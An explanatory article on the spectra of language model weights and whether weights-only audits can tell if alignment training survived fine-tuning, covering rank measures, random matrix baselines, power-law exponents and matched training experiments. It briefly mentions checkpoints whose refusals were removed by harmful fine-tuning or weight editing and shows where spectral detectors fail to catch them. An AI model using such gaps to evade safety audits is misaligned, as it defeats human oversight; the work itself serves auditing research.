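# Spectral signatures of alignment training in language model weights

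## What a weight spectrum is and what an auditor wants from it

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers stored in a few hundred large matrices. Every matrix has a spectrum, the list of its singular values, and each singular value gives the strength of the matrix along one of its principal directions. Anyone who has the model's file can compute these values without running the model. Researchers have been searching the values for traces of alignment training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They have also been looking for signs that later changes have damaged what that stage taught.

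Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights), trains it further on their own data, and uploads the result to a public hub such as Hugging Face. The hub, or a company that would like to use the model, wants to know whether the original safety training survived. It could send the model harmful requests and count how often it complies. But generating answers takes computing time for every upload, someone has to judge them, and the result covers only the requests that the testers thought of. A weights-only audit, which reads the parameters and never runs the model, would take less computing time and leave no answers to judge. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) decomposes the weight changes of models with three and four billion parameters in order to repair them, and the job takes minutes on a single graphics card. It is harder to tell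 whether such an audit would work well.

### Checkpoints and how people make them

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. A base model is the checkpoint that comes out of pretraining, when the model has learned only to continue text. An aligned model has been trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A safety-degraded checkpoint has lost some of that safety behaviour, perhaps because someone trained it on harmful material or edited its weights to suppress refusals. This can also happen by accident. Abro and Tahir report that fine-tuning on harmless data made their models less safe.

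Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. For each request in the training set, it raises the probability that the model assigns to the example answer.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. It makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. Developers often run DPO after SFT.

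LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts how training can change the weights, whatever the training objective. It freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to the original. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and a LoRA rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. People share B and A as a small file, called a LoRA adapter, or merge BA into the weights. Either way, the change has at most 16 nonzero singular values. LoRA imposes this low rank regardless of what the adapter learned.

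### Singular values and the update

A matrix W with m rows and n columns turns an input vector of length n into an output vector of length m. The singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The v's are input directions and the u's are output directions. All have length one, the v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. These are the singular vectors. The σ's are the singular values, which are nonnegative and by convention listed in descending order. Multiplying the matrix W by v₁ gives u₁ scaled by σ₁. Some papers instead plot the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of the singular values and so contain the same information.

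An auditor usually has something to compare an upload with. The reference checkpoint is the trusted parent model, which may itself be a base or an aligned model, and the update is the difference:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(reference)

The spectrum of the update ΔW is worth computing separately because the update is small. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports updates of 1 to 13% of the size of the weights in seven released pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. By Weyl's inequality, adding ΔW to W shifts each singular value of W by at most the largest singular value of ΔW. A small update therefore barely changes the large singular values of the full matrix, and an auditor who looks only at that matrix may miss it.

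The subtraction makes sense only with the right parent, and it is possible to pick the wrong one even from official releases. Altaf checked the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, by taking the cosine similarity between weights (1 for parallel, 0 for unrelated). The released SFT checkpoint had a cosine of 0.00 with the main revision of the released base model. It had a cosine of 0.995 with a file from a branch of the base model's repository, which was evidently the real parent. An auditor who subtracted the main revision would have measured the difference between two unrelated models.

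The storage format is a smaller source of error. Most released checkpoints use bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant bits of each weight. Rounding erases very small changes and adds a little noise to the rest, so part of a measured update can be an artefact of the file format.

### Shape and direction

An update's shape is the relative size of its singular values. For example, it may have a few large values and many tiny ones, or all of them may be about equal. The update's direction is which singular vectors it uses and with what sign.

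Shape leaves the sign out entirely. Multiply an update by −1 and the decomposition becomes

−ΔW = σ₁(−u₁)v₁ᵀ + σ₂(−u₂)v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors −u₁, −u₂ and so on are still perpendicular and have length one, so this is a singular value decomposition of −ΔW, with the same σ's. If an update teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, its negative, added to the same starting weights, would change every weight in the opposite direction. Any statistic that uses only the singular values would be identical for both updates.

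An update ΔW and its negative have the same singular values, but the full matrices W + ΔW and W − ΔW generally don't. For example, if W has singular values 5 and 1, and the update adds 1 along the stronger direction, the sum has values 6 and 1 while the difference has 4 and 1. The spectrum of a full weight matrix can therefore depend on the update's sign, but only through how the update lines up with W, and it doesn't indicate which of the two models is safer.

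Two updates with identical spectra can affect a model very differently, because the effect also depends on their directions. Altaf showed this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model. He computed the update that turns the base version into the instruction-tuned version. He then made a second update that kept the singular values for each attention and feed-forward matrix but replaced the singular vectors with random ones. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the base model scored 59.5%, the instruction-tuned model scored 64.5%, and the base model with the randomized update scored 5.8%. The base and instruction-tuned models used different prompts, so the five-point gain is a loose comparison, but this caveat does not apply to the drop to 5.8%.

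Comparing the directions of two updates requires other tools, which differ in how they treat sign. Subspace overlap takes the strongest few singular vectors of each update (Altaf uses sixteen) and measures how much the spaces they span overlap. It gives the same result if one update is replaced by its negative. Cosine similarity multiplies the two updates entry by entry, sums the products and divides by the product of the updates' norms. It keeps the sign, ranging from 1 for updates that point the same way to −1 for exact opposites.

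### How many directions an update uses

A list of 4096 singular values is hard to compare across models, so most studies reduce it to one number. The ordinary rank, which counts nonzero singular values, doesn't help with full fine-tuning because tiny random changes make every singular value slightly positive, which puts the count at its maximum. The usual replacements take the sizes of the singular values into account.

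- Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Rudelson and Vershynin (2008), in *Sampling from large matrices*, call it the numerical rank, and point out that it never exceeds the ordinary rank and that small perturbations hardly move it. Later texts, among them *Four lectures on probabilistic methods for data science* (2016), say stable rank.
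- Top-direction energy is the share of the total squared singular values that the largest one holds. For a single matrix it is one divided by the stable rank.
- Effective rank, which comes from Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, starts by dividing each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares q₁, q₂, … that add up to 1. The effective rank is exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), the exponential of the entropy of those shares. It lies between 1, when one direction has everything, and the ordinary rank, when all nonzero directions are equal.
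- Threshold count is the number of singular values that reach some fraction of the largest, commonly 1%.

Suppose a matrix has singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 104, so the stable rank is 104/100 = 1.04, and the top direction holds 96% of the energy. For the effective rank, the shares are 10/14 for the largest value and 1/14 for each of the other four. Their entropy is 0.994, and its exponential is about 2.7. All five values exceed 1% of the largest, so the threshold count is 5. The same spectrum therefore has about one, nearly three or five directions, depending on the measure.

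It might seem harmless for the measures to use different scales, provided that they rank updates in the same order. They need not do even that:

| Singular values | Stable rank | Effective rank | Threshold count | Top-direction energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.04 | 2.7 | 5 | 96% |
| 10, then one hundred 1s | 2 | 89 | 101 | 50% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 25% |

The matrix with a hundred small singular values is more concentrated than the matrix with four equal ones by stable rank, but far more spread out by effective rank. The two measures disagree because they give different weight to the long tail of small singular values. Stable rank squares the values, which shrinks the tail, so it mostly reflects the largest ones. In a simple count, a tiny direction counts equally with a dominant one.

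Altaf groups several of these measures into one family. If pᵢ is each squared singular value's share of their total, the rank of order α is (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)). Order 0 counts the nonzero directions, order 2 gives the participation ratio, and the limit as α goes to infinity is the stable rank. Higher orders give more weight to the strongest directions. Roy and Vetterli's effective rank is closely related but falls outside the family because it uses the singular values themselves, not their squares. Using the squares would lower the first row of the table from 2.7 to 1.24, so a reader has to check which version a paper uses before comparing its figures with another's. The cut-off in a threshold count is just as arbitrary, and raising it from 1% to 20% would reduce the first row's count from 5 directions to 1.

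None of these measures depends on the overall size of an update. Roy and Vetterli prove that multiplying a matrix by any nonzero number, even a negative one, leaves its effective rank unchanged, and the same holds for the other measures. An audit therefore needs to record size separately, usually as the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries or, equivalently, of the squared singular values.

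### What pure noise looks like

A stable rank of 400 means little until one knows what a matrix with no structure would give. Random matrix theory supplies that comparison. Take an m by n matrix whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. Its singular values are random too, but when the matrix is large they settle into a fixed pattern, the Marchenko–Pastur law. With m no larger than n and β = m/n, divide each squared singular value by s²n and call the result x. The density of x is then

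√((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πβx), between a = (1 − √β)² and b = (1 + √β)²

and zero elsewhere. The useful part is the edges. Translated back to singular values, nearly all of them lie between s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m), as *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010) states for entries of unit variance, and the largest sits close to the upper edge. For a square matrix the histogram is a quarter circle.

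The stable rank of noise follows in one step. The squared entries add up to about mns², which is also the sum of the squared singular values. Dividing by the square of the largest gives

mn / (√m + √n)²

The noise level s cancels. The noise value is 1024 for a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a quarter of the maximum rank, and about 455 for a 1024 by 4096 matrix, or 44% of the maximum. Stable ranks, even as fractions of full rank, are therefore hard to compare between matrices of different shapes without the corresponding noise values. Altaf tested the formula on differences between two random initialisations of a small Qwen model, and it held to within 0.01 of full rank for every matrix shape. Real fine-tuning updates fall well below the noise value. The formula does not suit LoRA adapters, because their rank of 16 or so caps the stable rank.

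Freshly initialised weights are random numbers and follow the law. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the law with the trained weights of three language models. They found that some kinds of matrix were still close to it, while others had developed singular values well outside the predicted range. The singular values that noise could produce are called the bulk, and the few that stand above it are called spikes. (Other studies of whole weight matrices fit a power-law exponent to the tail.) Abro and Tahir describe updates in the same way, as a few spikes that carry what the training was meant to teach and a bulk of noise left over from thousands of small training steps.

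How strong must a signal be before it shows as a spike? Suppose someone adds to the noise a single piece θuvᵀ, with unit vectors u and v and strength θ. One might expect it to appear once θ exceeds the largest singular value of the noise. In fact half of that is enough for a square matrix. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove that there is a sharp threshold. They work with noise of variance 1/m in an n by m matrix, where the threshold is (n/m)^(1/4). Rescaling to entries of standard deviation s multiplies this by s√m, which gives

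θ > s(mn)^(1/4)

Below that strength the largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk, as though the signal were absent, and the top singular vectors of the sum have essentially no overlap with u and v. (This holds exactly only in the limit of very large matrices.)

For a 4096 by 4096 update with s = 0.0001, the edge of the bulk is 0.0001 × (64 + 64) = 0.0128, and the threshold is 0.0001 × 64 = 0.0064. The formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give the following values for signals of various strengths. The last column is the squared overlap between the observed singular vector and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

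| True strength of the signal | Largest singular value observed | Match with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 0.0128 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 0.0070 | 0.01285 | 0.16 |
| 0.0128 | 0.0160 | 0.75 |
| 0.0256 | 0.0272 | 0.94 |

The second row matters most to an auditor. A signal just past the threshold produces a singular value barely above the edge of the bulk and a singular vector that points mostly in the wrong direction. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, show that to recover a signal from noise, the cutoff should lie above that edge, at (4/√3)s√n for a square matrix, or 0.0148 here. Keeping a component closer to the edge adds more error than it removes. Since s is normally unknown, they estimate the noise from the median singular value, which a few spikes hardly change, and set the cutoff at 2.858 times the median.

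The threshold applies to an auditor who doesn't know the signal's directions, u and v. An auditor who knows them can detect much weaker signals by computing uᵀΔWv, which equals the signal's strength, including its sign, plus noise of standard deviation s. In the example, the signal of 0.0050 that was undetectable in the spectrum would be 50 times the noise's standard deviation.

All of this assumes that the noise entries are independent, but gradient descent on any data leaves correlated changes across a matrix. Altaf warns that any difference between two trained matrices will look more structured than Gaussian noise, even if the two models are unrelated. An update that departs from the Marchenko–Pastur law therefore has some structure, but that structure could have come from almost anything.

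### Scoring a detector

A detector for safety-degraded checkpoints gives each checkpoint a score, and the auditor flags those above some cut-off. The true positive rate is the share of degraded checkpoints that the auditor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy ones flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates.

Researchers often report the AUROC because it does not depend on the choice of cut-off. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen degraded checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value far below 0.5 means the score distinguishes the two groups but tends to be higher for healthy checkpoints.

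A detector with a high AUROC can still be a poor screen, because most uploads are presumably fine. On a hub with 10,000 new models, 100 of them degraded, a detector that catches 90% of the degraded models at a false positive rate of 5% would flag 90 degraded models and 495 healthy ones. About five in six of its alarms would be false. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would leave about ten false alarms, but the AUROC alone isn't enough to work out how many degraded models the detector would still catch.

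Small samples can also mislead an auditor. With five degraded and five healthy checkpoints, a score unrelated to degradation will separate the two groups perfectly once in 252 tries on average. Each spectrum yields dozens of candidate statistics, and every layer has seven types of matrix, so a researcher who tries them all on ten models can expect to find a perfect detector by luck. The remedy is to test the chosen statistic on checkpoints that played no part in choosing it.

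### Three audit questions

The hub's worry about safety training covers three questions, and evidence that settles one of them can leave the others open.

An auditor with the right reference checkpoint can check whether the weights changed by subtracting one set from the other, up to rounding error. The Frobenius norm of the difference measures the size of the change. Comparing spectra is a less direct test and can miss a change, because rotating a weight matrix leaves all its singular values unchanged even though the model would no longer work.

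An auditor wants to know whether the change to the weights came from alignment training. Comparing the change with noise is too easy a test, since any training would pass it. The informative comparison is with the same model after the same amount of training on something else, such as encyclopaedia articles or program code. If those updates have the same shape as the alignment update, the shape is a mark of training in general.

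An auditor can't tell whether a change made a model less safe just by knowing what kind of training took place. Fine-tuning on medical questions has nothing to do with alignment but may still weaken the model's refusals, and an SFT run on instructions can have every formal feature of alignment training yet teach the model to comply with harmful requests. To find out for any one checkpoint, someone has to run it and measure its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it complies with. Researchers who build a spectral detector need these measurements to label their examples, and errors in the labels carry over into the detector.

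## Spectra of whole weight matrices before and after alignment

The easiest audit to run would need no reference checkpoint, so the hub would not have to work out which parent model's weights to subtract. It would compute the singular values of the uploaded weights W and look for a feature that aligned models share and other models lack. One existing theory links the spectrum of W to how well a network has learned, and it provides a single number to check.

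### Power-law tails and the exponent alpha

Freshly initialised weights follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, so their spectrum stops at a sharp edge. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney observed that in many well-trained networks the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW instead thin out gradually, roughly as a power law:

p(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

Here λ is an eigenvalue (a squared singular value), p(λ) is the density of eigenvalues near λ, and the exponent alpha sets how quickly that density falls as λ grows. A small alpha means a heavy tail, with a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest. Martin and Mahoney built heavy-tailed self-regularisation theory on this observation. The name refers to the idea that training gives the weights structure even without an explicit regularisation penalty. According to the theory, a heavy tail reflects correlations learned from the data, so alpha should indicate, without test data,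 how well a layer has trained.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, calculate alpha with the Hill estimator. It sorts the n eigenvalues in ascending order, takes the largest k, and compares each of them with the next one down:

α = 1 + k / [ln(λₙ/λₙ₋ₖ) + ln(λₙ₋₁/λₙ₋ₖ) + … + ln(λₙ₋ₖ₊₁/λₙ₋ₖ)]

They set k to n/2, so the estimate uses the upper half of the spectrum. For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, the upper half is 4 and 8, and the next one down is 2. The logarithms of 4/2 and 8/2 are 0.69 and 1.39, which gives an alpha of 1 + 2/2.08 = 1.96. The eigenvalues 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are less spread out, give 2.82. The formula uses only ratios of eigenvalues, so multiplying W by a constant leaves alpha unchanged. Reordering the rows or columns of W doesn't change it either.

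The estimator returns an alpha even when the tail doesn't follow a power law. With k = n/2, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives an alpha of about 2.1 for a square matrix of pure noise and about 3.3 for a 4096 by 14336 noise matrix, the shape of the feed-forward matrices in Llama 3.1 8B. An alpha of 2.8 is therefore above the noise value for a square matrix but below it for a feed-forward matrix of this shape, so no single value of alpha can identify a well-trained matrix.

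Sources disagree on what a large alpha means. Zhang and colleagues write that layers with a larger alpha tend to be "over-trained" and layers with a smaller one "under-trained". This is hard to reconcile with their own pretraining measurements, in which alpha starts high in the random weights and falls as the model learns. It also conflicts with the usual form of the theory, in which a large alpha marks a layer that has learned little.

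Whole-matrix spectra change with the amount of pretraining, though not always as the theory predicts. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models from scratch on 20 to 400 billion tokens (word pieces). At 20 billion tokens, the spectra of the attention matrices were developing the predicted power-law tail. From 100 billion onwards, these spectra had outliers and several narrow peaks, which no power law describes. The feed-forward matrices stayed closer to a power law, but the fit got worse with more pretraining while the models got better. Borodin and colleagues also tried ranking attention heads by importance using the power-law exponent, but this and similar simple spectral measures did about as well as a random order.

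### Alpha across several hundred models

Zhang and colleagues compute one alpha for each matrix. A model has seven types of matrix in every layer, so a 32-layer model gets 224 values, which they call its spectral signature. To compare two models, they take one type of matrix at a time, rank the layers by alpha in each model, and correlate the two rankings. The similarity is the average of the seven correlations. A similarity of 1 means the two models rank the layers in the same order for all seven types.

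Their first example is Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI put through its own post-training (the general term for all training after pretraining, alignment included). The two spectra are almost identical, with an alpha of about 2.85 in both. Llama 2, which Meta pretrained separately, is clearly apart. The broader comparisons look much the same:

| Comparison | Similarity |
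|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and six fine-tuned versions of it | 0.97–0.99 |
| Three models trained with reinforcement learning and their parents | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 7B and six models from other families | 0.60–0.92 |
| Llama 2 7B and a copy with noise as large as its weights | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 7B and a copy with 70% of its weights set to zero | 0.40 |

This stability makes the signature useful for tracing a model's lineage. Zhang and colleagues collected 128 models derived from eight base models and assigned each one to the base with the most similar signature. Of these assignments, 98.4% were correct, and the few errors mostly involved two versions of Mistral 7B. Computing a signature for a seven-billion-parameter model took under six minutes on one graphics card.

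A lineage test needs a statistic that an upload shares with its parent, whatever the uploader has done to it since. This stability makes the statistic unsuitable for detecting alignment, which requires a value that differs between the two. An auditor who measures an alpha of 2.85 in the relevant matrix can infer that the model probably belongs to the Llama 3.1 family, but not whether it is the base or the aligned model, because both have the same value.

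The noise result also suggests that the signature may miss damage to a model. Noise as large as the weights lowered the similarity only to 0.97, about the level of an ordinary fine-tune. In an experiment described below, Altaf ruined a small model with noise about an eighth the size of its weights. A signature that hardly responds to much larger noise is unlikely to reveal a change that only weakens refusals.

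Alpha does seem to predict some benchmark scores, however. Using 499 models, Zhang and colleagues predicted scores from signatures alone, by averaging the scores of the three models with the most similar signatures. The average error was about two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and three on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Much of this accuracy may reflect family membership, because a model's nearest neighbours are often its relatives, which tend to score alike. But the signature does contain some information beyond family. Among fine-tuned models from two families that had gained more than five points over their base, the predicted order was significantly related to the true order in seven of eight tests. These results leave open whether alpha can predict safety, because none of the four benchmarks measures refusals of harmful requests, and a model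 can lose its refusals while keeping its general knowledge.

Heavier training has a visible effect. Within the Llama 2 family, descendants of Code Llama, which Meta trained further on a large volume of code, form their own cluster. Most alignment training changes the weights far less.

### Why the singular values barely move

Small updates are hard to see in W because of Weyl's inequality, the limit on how far an update can shift each singular value. For every i,

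|σᵢ(W + ΔW) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ σ₁(ΔW)

The proof is short. For any input vector x of length one, the outputs (W + ΔW)x and Wx differ by ΔWx, whose length is at most σ₁(ΔW). Each i-dimensional space of inputs has a shortest output length for inputs of length one, and the i-th singular value of a matrix is the largest of these shortest lengths over all such spaces. Since adding ΔW changes no output length by more than σ₁(ΔW), it changes the i-th singular value by at most σ₁(ΔW).

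In a 4096 by 4096 matrix with entries of typical size 0.02, an update with entries of typical size 0.0016, or 8% of the weights, has a Frobenius norm of 0.0016 × 4096, or about 6.6. If the update's stable rank is 340, its largest singular value is 6.6/√340, or about 0.36, and the update can shift each singular value of the matrix by at most that amount. A matrix of pure noise with entries of typical size 0.02 would have a largest singular value of about 2.56, and trained weights usually exceed that. The limit of 0.36 is a modest fraction of the leading singular values but a large fraction of those near the bottom of the spectrum.

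In practice the values move much less than Weyl's inequality permits. For a small update,

σᵢ(W + ΔW) ≈ σᵢ(W) + uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the singular vectors of W. Only the part of the update that lines up with both vectors counts. Unless the update favours that pair, the last term is about the size of a single entry of ΔW, which is 0.0016 in the example and less than a two-hundredth of the limit.

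Singular vectors have no such protection. Write aᵢⱼ for uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ. If two singular values are close together, the update turns their vectors towards each other by an angle of roughly

(aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ) / 2(σᵢ − σⱼ)

The gap between the singular values is in the denominator, so a tiny update can produce a large rotation where the values are crowded. In the example, 4096 singular values span a range of about 2.6, so neighbouring values are 0.0006 apart on average. This gap is smaller than the typical aᵢⱼ of 0.0016, so neighbouring singular vectors in the crowded part of the spectrum mix thoroughly. The few largest singular values are further apart, so their vectors rotate less.

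Any small enough update leaves the singular values of W nearly unchanged, whether it comes from alignment, harmful fine-tuning or random noise.

### Stable values and rotating vectors

Experiments on real training runs agree with the algebra. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to play a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. They used SFT first, then reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of showing it examples. In both stages, the singular values changed by at most 0.005, and the changes were not concentrated among the largest or smallest values.

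Jin and colleagues then tested whether those small changes mattered. During SFT, accuracy under the training rule kept rising, but accuracy under the changed rule peaked early and then fell. Replacing the singular values in the final SFT weights with those from the earlier peak, while keeping the final singular vectors, hardly changed accuracy under either rule. Restoring the earlier vectors and keeping the final values changed it much more. In the Llama model, restoring the leading 768 vectors in each matrix recovered some of the lost ability under the changed rule, but restoring vectors had less effect in the Qwen model. These tests measured arithmetic, not refusals, and Jin and colleagues caution that they do not give a complete causal account.

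The evidence on how far the vectors turn is less clear. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an early draft by the same lead author, reports angles of 25 to 30 degrees for the leading vectors of one first-layer matrix, rising towards 90 degrees in the tail. Its curves for SFT and reinforcement learning lie on top of each other. For SFT, the later paper reports angles under one degree for comparisons of up to the leading 384 directions, and about 14 degrees at 512.

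Interventions during training suggest that rotation of the leading directions does matter. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a penalty for this rotation, and its Llama and Qwen models forgot less of their earlier abilities while learning mathematics.

Borodin and colleagues ran a similar transplant on a larger scale. They continued pretraining OLMo 2 models of up to 13 billion parameters on mathematics, instructions, code or ordinary text, mostly with 20 billion tokens. The spectra barely changed. Restoring the original singular values in the adapted models left their quality unchanged, so the new skills depended on the singular vectors. The vectors that changed most belonged to the narrow peaks in the spectrum, where singular values are close together and the formula above predicts the largest rotations.

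He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, describe the same changes as a simple rule. They divided each singular value of a post-trained model by the corresponding value in its base model. Apart from the smallest singular values, the ratio was nearly the same across the spectrum and across layers. The left and right singular vectors also rotated together, which gives

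W(post-trained) ≈ c · U Q Σ Qᵀ Vᵀ

where UΣVᵀ is the decomposition of the base weights, Q is a rotation and c is a constant. None of the shape measures, alpha included, would register the constant c.

He and Cao present both regularities as effects of post-training, but their comparison doesn't rule out simpler explanations. Their main base model is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For contrast, they used the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the ratios followed no regular pattern. Altaf puts the difference between those two models at 156% of the size of the general model's weights, far more than in any base and instruction-tuned pair he measured. The irregular ratios may therefore reflect the size of the change rather than its purpose. Any small update would also tend to produce the coordinated rotation, because the formula for the angle is the same for left and right vectors when two singular values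 are nearly equal.

He and Cao report one exception that depends on the kind of post-training. Reasoning models learn from long worked solutions written by a stronger model. In these models, the attention-output matrices, which combine the results of a layer's attention heads, had larger ratios than every other type of matrix. The instruction-tuned models did not show this. Singular values can therefore sometimes reveal the kind of training, but an auditor needs the base model to compute the ratios, and this pattern indicates training in reasoning rather than refusal.

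### The dispute over effective rank

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, drew a much broader conclusion from the stability of W. They compared the effective rank of matrices in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, sampling three layers of each model, and found nearly identical values. One attention matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 both before and after post-training. Across all the models, effective rank averaged about 85% of its maximum possible value.

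Wu and colleagues took this as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to answer in. They reasoned that if the effective rank is unchanged, post-training must largely preserve the singular subspaces of the weights, and therefore the model's knowledge.

That step does not follow, because effective rank does not depend on the singular vectors. Replacing them all with random ones would wipe out the model's knowledge without changing the effective rank.

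Small updates are also a problem for the argument. Weyl's inequality doesn't determine how much the effective rank can change, because effective rank is sensitive to the smallest singular values, which can shift by a large fraction of their size. Altaf therefore tested this directly with a variant of his randomized-update experiment on Qwen3-0.6B. He added plain Gaussian noise to the base model, scaled in each matrix to match the size of the real post-training update, and measured both effective rank and GSM8K accuracy.

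| Qwen3-0.6B | Change in effective rank of W | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 59.5% |
| Base model plus random update | 0.50% | 4.1% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.13% | 64.5% |

A second random draw scored 4.8%, and adding noise to the instruction-tuned model cut its accuracy to 11.9%. Some of the drop came from rambling answers that ran into the length limit. But of the answers the noisy base models finished, only 7 to 8% were right, compared with 63% for the intact base model.

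Prompt format complicates the comparison between noise and the real update. When Altaf added the real update to the base model and kept the base model's prompt, accuracy was only 19.9%, mostly because the length limit cut off the model's long, chatty solutions. Of the answers the model finished, 42% were right, so the real update was still far less destructive than noise.

In this experiment, a random update that wrecked the model left the effective rank almost as stable as real post-training did, so a stable effective rank does not show that a change is superficial. The experiment does not settle whether alignment is superficial, and it does not contradict the evidence on that question from models' outputs. Altaf also measured the loss of accuracy on only one small model and one task, and larger models may tolerate noise better.

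His measurements do contain one sign of structure. In seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, both real and random updates changed the effective rank by at most 0.5%, but the real updates changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random ones. Real updates evidently fit the existing weights in a way that noise does not. An auditor would need the parent model to see this, and would then have to check whether training on unrelated text has the same effect. Altaf's matched training runs provide this kind of control for the updates themselves.

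Wu and colleagues also built a method on effective rank, called Timber, which tests the measure in practice. Timber computes the effective rank of the update, keeps that many of its strongest directions, and shrinks the rest. They report average gains of 0.4 to 1.7 points across seven models. For Qwen3-0.6B, the largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 23.7% to 28.8%.

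Altaf could not reproduce that gain. In his tests, the effective-rank cut-off, which leaves 98.9% of this update's energy unchanged, moved GPQA-Diamond accuracy by less than a point, with a margin of error of about three points either way. His prompts and length limits differed from the original ones, so a small gain remains possible. On GSM8K, the recommended setting had no measurable effect, whereas multiplying the whole update by about 0.75 raised accuracy by 3.4 points. That scaling seemed to lower accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, so it isn't a general improvement.

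## Alignment updates compared with noise and with unrelated training

Alignment training hardly changes the singular values of W, so a test for it probably has to use the update, ΔW. An auditor could use the shape of ΔW if alignment training shaped it differently from training on other material, which Altaf tested in October 2026.

### Matched training runs

Altaf fine-tuned all the attention and feed-forward weights of two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, which have roughly 500 million and 360 million parameters. He trained separate copies of each model on four kinds of text:

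- 10,000 instructions with example answers, from the public dataset Alpaca-cleaned
- Wikipedia articles
- Python code
- Wikipedia articles with the words of each article in random order

For each model, every run used the same optimizer settings and the same amount of text. Training lasted three epochs, with about 1.75 million tokens per epoch for Qwen and 1.9 million for SmolLM2. The shuffled articles keep the frequency of each word but leave little else to learn. Altaf repeated the other three runs with a new random seed and data sample to see how much the results vary by chance.

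For preference training, he started from the instruction-tuned Qwen model and ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. He then ran a control on the same pairs, but swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of them, which left no consistent preference to learn. Swapping every pair would have taught the opposite preferences. On about 190 held-out pairs, the DPO model favoured the better answer 65% of the time (74% with a second seed), and the control did so 51% of the time, which is chance level.

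The table gives the results for Qwen, averaged over 168 attention and feed-forward matrices. The noise row is the difference between two random initialisations of the model.

| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stable rank, as a fraction of full rank | Top-direction energy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Code | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Shuffled words | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| DPO | 0.053 | 5.8% |
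| DPO, half the pairs swapped | 0.055 | 5.7% |
| Pretrained weights | 0.178 | 2.2% |
| Noise | 0.436 | 0.6% |

The instruction update has a stable rank 4.5 times lower than that of noise, so it is clearly not random. But the Wikipedia and code updates are just as far below noise. The three differ by less than 0.005, and the 95% intervals for the differences all include zero.

On SmolLM2, the stable rank did depend on the training data. It was 0.020 for Wikipedia, 0.025 for instructions and 0.034 for code, and a second seed changed these values by at most 0.0003. Because the value for instructions fell between those for the two kinds of text unrelated to alignment, a single cut-off on stable rank could not separate instructions from both.

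The stable rank also depends on the amount of training. Python files are long, so with equal tokens the code runs took about 700 optimizer steps, compared with 1,840 for instructions. When Altaf trained on code for about as many steps as on instructions, which took more than twice the tokens, the stable rank rose from 0.094 to 0.114 on Qwen and from 0.034 to 0.042 on SmolLM2. On Qwen, that increase is larger than any of the differences between instructions, Wikipedia and code. An auditor usually doesn't know how long an uploader trained.

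Training on shuffled words produced the most concentrated updates on both models. On Qwen, this update was almost exactly as large as the Wikipedia update, but its stable rank was less than half as high. A very concentrated update therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything useful. Altaf checked whether the difference arose because the shuffled text mainly pushed the model towards frequent words. This doesn't explain it, because the strongest directions of the instruction and code updates also lined up with word frequency in the later layers. He has no other explanation.

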